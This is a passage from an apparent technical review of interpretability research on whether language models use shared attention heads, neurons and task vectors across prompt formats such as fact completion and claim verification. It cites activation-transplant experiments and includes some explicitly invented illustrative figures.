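| The whole task | Heads and MLP blocks, top 10% | 0.56 | about 0.05 |
| Only the search method | Heads and MLP blocks, top 10% | 0.23 | about 0.05 |

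These figures are comparable only if the unit, the cut-off and the search method are the same for all of them. Taken at face value, they would mean that addition has more in common with science questions than with addition in words.

For completion and verification, that means making at least two further counts in the same way. One would compare two halves of the completion prompts, to show how high the overlap could go. The other would compare completing facts with an unrelated true/false task, such as judging grammar, to show how much the model shares between any completion and any verdict. Here are invented results for two models:

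| Circuits compared | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Completing and verifying the same facts | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two halves of the completion prompts | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Completing facts and judging grammar | 0.10 | 0.50 |

In both models, completion and verification have an overlap of 0.50, far above chance. In model A, this is 80% of the way from completion's overlap with an unrelated task, judging grammar, to the highest overlap the method can reach, so most of the shared components have something to do with the facts. In model B, completion overlaps as much with judging grammar as with verification, so the 0.50 is no evidence that the two formats share a way of handling facts.

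## Moving a head's activity from one prompt to another

Counting the heads that two formats share can't settle whether they share a computation, because one head can do different things in two prompts, and different heads can do the same thing. A more direct test is to move a head's activity from one prompt into another, which *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) calls an interchange intervention. If a head's output makes the rest of the model add, putting that output into a subtraction prompt should make the model add there too, whereas removing the head would show only that the model depends on it.

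However, the transplant moves a head's output, not its weights. Suppose a copy-suppressing head attends to "BBC" in one prompt. If we move its output into a prompt where the planted answer is "Sony", it would still lower the logit of "BBC" and not that of "Sony", even though the head performs the same function in both prompts. The test therefore works best for heads whose output determines which operation later layers perform. For other heads, a failed transplant doesn't show that the computation differs.

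### Four tests of what a head does

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four properties that researchers often treat as one:

1. **Necessity.** Setting the head's output to zero damages one kind of task more than others.
2. **Decodability.** A simple linear classifier can identify the task from the head's output.
3. **Same-prompt repair.** After the head is removed, restoring its normal activity on the same prompt undoes the damage.
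4. **Cross-prompt transfer.** Activity from a prompt that asks for one operation makes the model perform it on a prompt that asks for another.

The study tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on five task families: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd or even, ordering dates, and clock times. Roughly eight of the 15 combinations of model and task received the full transfer test with controls. Questions about facts, such as capitals, served only as a comparison for the first test.

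Many heads passed the early tests. For each model and task, Quirke selected the five heads whose removal did the most selective damage, and a classifier identified the task family from their combined outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy. But the classifier did at least as well with randomly chosen heads from the same layers, so we can learn little about a particular head from its passing the second test.

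### The clock-time heads

The clock-time prompts ask what time it is some hours before or after a given time. Removing the five selected heads from Qwen lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, making that answer about 15% as likely as before (e⁻¹·⁸⁷⁵ ≈ 0.15). The largest loss on any other task was 0.486 nats.

The first of these heads, L0H0, looked especially promising. Restoring its activity at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing the head, while restoring its activity at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. The head evidently matters while the model processes the prompt, which is when a head that selects the operation should matter.

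Quirke then moved the head's activity from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. Without a control, this increase does not show that the move transferred addition.

The control used a source prompt that asked for the same operation as the target but differed in other ways. Transplanting L0H0's activity between these prompts could not introduce a new operation, yet it raised the source prompt's answer by 1.338. Impossible times and other distractors also became more likely. Addition may still have contributed a little to the first result, but that result can be explained without it.

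This is unsurprising because L0H0 is in the first layer, where heads receive only the individual tokens and no earlier layer has processed the question.

Other heads that passed the repair test did no better:

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired at prompt tokens | Change in source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, properties of numbers | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
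| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | L8H1 | 95% | +0.126 |

The small rise in Mistral's comparisons has the same problem as the clock-time result. The transplant moved the source answer 0.236 closer to the right one, but a control with the same relation moved it 0.279 closer.

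### What a failed transplant leaves open

The negative result could have come from a method unable to detect a transfer, so Quirke also tried the method on states known to carry a task. In Qwen, adding such a state to comparison prompts that left the task unclear raised success from 26.7% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, adding the same state left success at zero. It is apparently easier to supply a missing instruction this way than to override an explicit one.

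The other positive control was a two-layer transformer trained to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact state for the operation, and the intervention raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best control. The other two runs formed no strong state of this kind, so they couldn't test the method.

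Neither control shows that the method can detect an operation carried by an attention head when the prompt asks for a different operation. Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that the real models lack a transferable state. MLPs or larger groups of heads could carry it. The single-step tasks also had only 25 fixed-template prompts each. A test on expressions such as (a + b) × c produced no switched answers in 32 attempts in either direction, but it covered only Qwen.

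Activity moved from a completion prompt into a verification prompt would also have to override the instruction to answer "True" or "False", so a failure would be weak evidence that the two tasks use different computations. A success would be much more informative, provided the effect was larger than in the controls.

### Function vectors

The states that Quirke used as a positive control in Qwen come from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, who found that some heads do carry a transferable task. Their method has four steps:

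1. Give the model solved examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Put one head's average into the shuffled run and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes. Repeat for every head and task.
4. Select the heads with the largest average effects and add up their outputs for one task.

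The sum is the task's function vector:

vₜ = Σ āₕ,ₜ

Here āₕ,ₜ is the average output of head h on task t, and the sum runs over the selected heads. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads.

They added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts with no examples. Averaged over six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of Llama 2 70B rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. (They tested only questions the model could answer when given ten examples.)

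Some vectors also worked when the prompt's wording called for a different answer. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an antonym 2.4% of the time without the antonym vector and 52.7% of the time with it. Overriding an instruction is therefore possible in at least one model, although Quirke's attempt in Qwen failed.

This is compatible with Quirke's results for heads. A function vector averages over many prompts, which removes most of the details of any single prompt, and it combines heads whose activity can restore a task. Quirke chose heads whose removal did damage, then moved their activity from individual prompts. The two selection methods can find different heads.

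Task states can also survive rewording. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks in six models with eight wordings per task, using vectors from the whole residual stream instead of selected heads. For the tasks where steering worked best in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a vector from one wording lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy when applied to another. The logit lens decoded some vectors into incoherent lists of words, even though they steered the model more than 90% of the time. Ortu and colleagues' head scores rely on that lens, so they could miss heads that carry this kind of information.

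The method doesn't always work. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to trigger tasks without examples in Gemma 3 models.

### Heads that cause an answer and heads that ignore format

A reworded question still needs the same kind of answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tests larger changes by comparing open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple-choice questions. It covers seven relations, including antonyms and cause and effect, in four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

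They looked for two kinds of head. Causal heads were those whose activity restored the right answer, as in the function-vector method. Format-invariant heads gave similar outputs for prompts that used the same relation, regardless of format. In every model, the top five heads of each kind had no heads in common, and the top 20 of each kind shared at most four.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open and multiple-choice questions, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions. The difference in answer type, a word for open questions and a letter for multiple-choice ones, doesn't fully explain this, because the multiple-choice vectors still grouped together when the model had to answer with a word.

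When a prompt mixed antonyms with French translations, an antonym vector from open-ended English questions made Llama 3.1 70B more likely to answer "sweet" for "salty". The vector from multiple-choice questions instead raised the probability of an opening bracket, the first character of a multiple-choice answer, by 53 percentage points. A vector built from the format-invariant heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points even when it came from multiple-choice questions. But these vectors had little effect unless the relation was already present in the prompt, so the heads may help the model recognise a task without being able to start it.

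Opiełka and colleagues also moved individual heads' activity between formats. The table shows the largest average increase that any single head produced in the right answer's probability in Llama 3.1 70B:

| Activity from | Moved into | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Open, French | Open, English | 0.41 |
| Multiple choice | Open, English | 0.23 |
| Open, English | Open, French | 0.22 |
| Multiple choice | Open, French | 0.12 |
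| Open, English | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| Open, French | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

The most effective heads again included causal heads but no format-invariant ones. Opiełka and colleagues take this as evidence that the causal heads drive the task in every format. Their claim is well supported for open questions, but the effects are tiny for multiple choice, perhaps because the activity doesn't fit the new format or because no single head has much influence in it. Moving activity between two multiple-choice prompts would give a baseline.

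Activity from a task in which the model chooses an answer from a short list helped it produce an answer in another task, but moving activity in the opposite direction hardly helped, so testing only one direction would have been misleading. This asymmetry matters for claim verification, in which the model also chooses from a short list.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, found another asymmetry between instructions and solved examples. The two formats shared only four of their top 20 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and seven in Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers built vectors by choosing heads with one format and taking those heads' activity from the other. Heads chosen with instructions generally worked better with activity from examples than heads chosen with examples did with activity from instructions.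 A head can evidently contribute to a format without being among the most important heads for it.

### The same facts in different formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, come closer to comparing completion with verification. They gave four models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, the same facts as fill-in-the-blank prompts, open questions, multiple-choice questions and statements to verify. For each fact in each format, they trained a mask to select a small set of heads and MLP neurons that affected only that fact in that format.

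To test such a set, they replaced the subject with a placeholder, so that "France" became "xx", and restored the selected components' activity from the normal prompt. For official languages in OLMo 2 7B, this recovered 69 to 102% of the lost accuracy in the format they had chosen the components for. Restoring the same components in other formats recovered little, and removing them there did at most 8% damage, compared with 29 to 89% in the first format.

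This is good evidence that formats rely partly on different components, even for a single fact. It is weaker evidence that they share nothing important, because the training penalised any set that affected another format, so it would tend to exclude components that every format uses. Verification was also the hardest format to isolate. It scored 0.25 on a scale where 0 means perfect separation, while the formats that require producing an answer averaged 0.11.

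Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* that a model can store a fact but fail to retrieve it when the prompt has a different format. They trained Pythia 410M on statements about invented capitals. The model could then complete "The capital of X is" almost every time, but never "- Capital of X:". When they replaced the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt with its state from the first, accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3%.

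The transplanted state could have contained the answer, so Jang and colleagues also took a state from a prompt about a different country. Accuracy was still 95.1%, and it was 94.6% with a state from a question about currencies. The transplanted state must therefore have supplied something general about retrieving a fact. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) also uses activity from a different question to separate a reusable signal from the names and numbers in one problem.

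Most of the benefit came from replacing the final colon with "is", since a transplanted state without any country recovered 73.4% at the same layer. Both prompts also call for a city name, and the intervention moved the whole residual stream instead of one head's output. Still, two formats can use the same stored fact even when one fails completely.

### Different neurons, compatible activity

Low overlap between circuits doesn't rule out shared structure either. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, studied tasks that move forwards or backwards around a cycle, such as finding the day two days after Wednesday or the month before March. In Qwen2.5 7B, seven of nine task families passed their checks, and for each of these they searched a single layer for a small set of MLP neurons that preserved most of the right answer's lead when they set the layer's other neurons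 to zero. The median Jaccard overlap between these sets was 0.122, which means two sets of equal size would share about 22% of their neurons.

They then tested whether activity from one task could help with another. For example, they removed the weekday neurons while the model answered a question about months, then gave those neurons the values they had on a weekday question. They measured the repair as

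R = (Mₚ − Mₐ) / (M_f − Mₐ)

where M is the right answer's lead over the best wrong one in the full model (M_f), after the removal (Mₐ) and after the transplant (Mₚ). If the lead falls from 4 to 2 and the transplant brings it back to 3.5, R is 0.75.

The repair was 0.651 higher when the weekday and month questions required the same shift, such as two steps forward, than when they required different shifts. This is an average over 42 ordered pairs of task families (95% confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838). The activity evidently contains information about the shift that is usable in the other task.

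The matching transplant had a smaller advantage over the other two controls, one that used the same shift but started half a cycle away and one that used random neurons. Its advantage over all three controls averaged only 0.252. If the 0.252 and 0.651 averages cover the same transplants, its average advantage over these two controls was only about 0.05, since (3 × 0.252 − 0.651) / 2 ≈ 0.05. Most of the large gap therefore seems to come from the wrong shift doing unusually badly. That still suggests a shared code, because the wrong weekday shift would be unlikely to disrupt a month question so much if the model represented the two shifts in unrelated ways.

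The transplanted set includes any neurons that the two tasks share, and those could account for much of the repair, so the experiment doesn't show that entirely different neurons can replace one another. The evidence concerns MLP neurons, not attention heads, and nearly all of it comes from one model.

A similar design could test whether Pythia's heads carry the planted employer in the same way in completion and verification. Suppose the claim and the evidence both say that the BBC employs Hinton, so the model answers "True". Moving in activity from a completion prompt that names Sony should change the answer to "False", while activity from one that names the BBC should leave it unchanged. If the claim names Sony and the evidence names the BBC, the Sony activity should change the answer from "False" to "True". A general bias towards "False" couldn't produce both changes.
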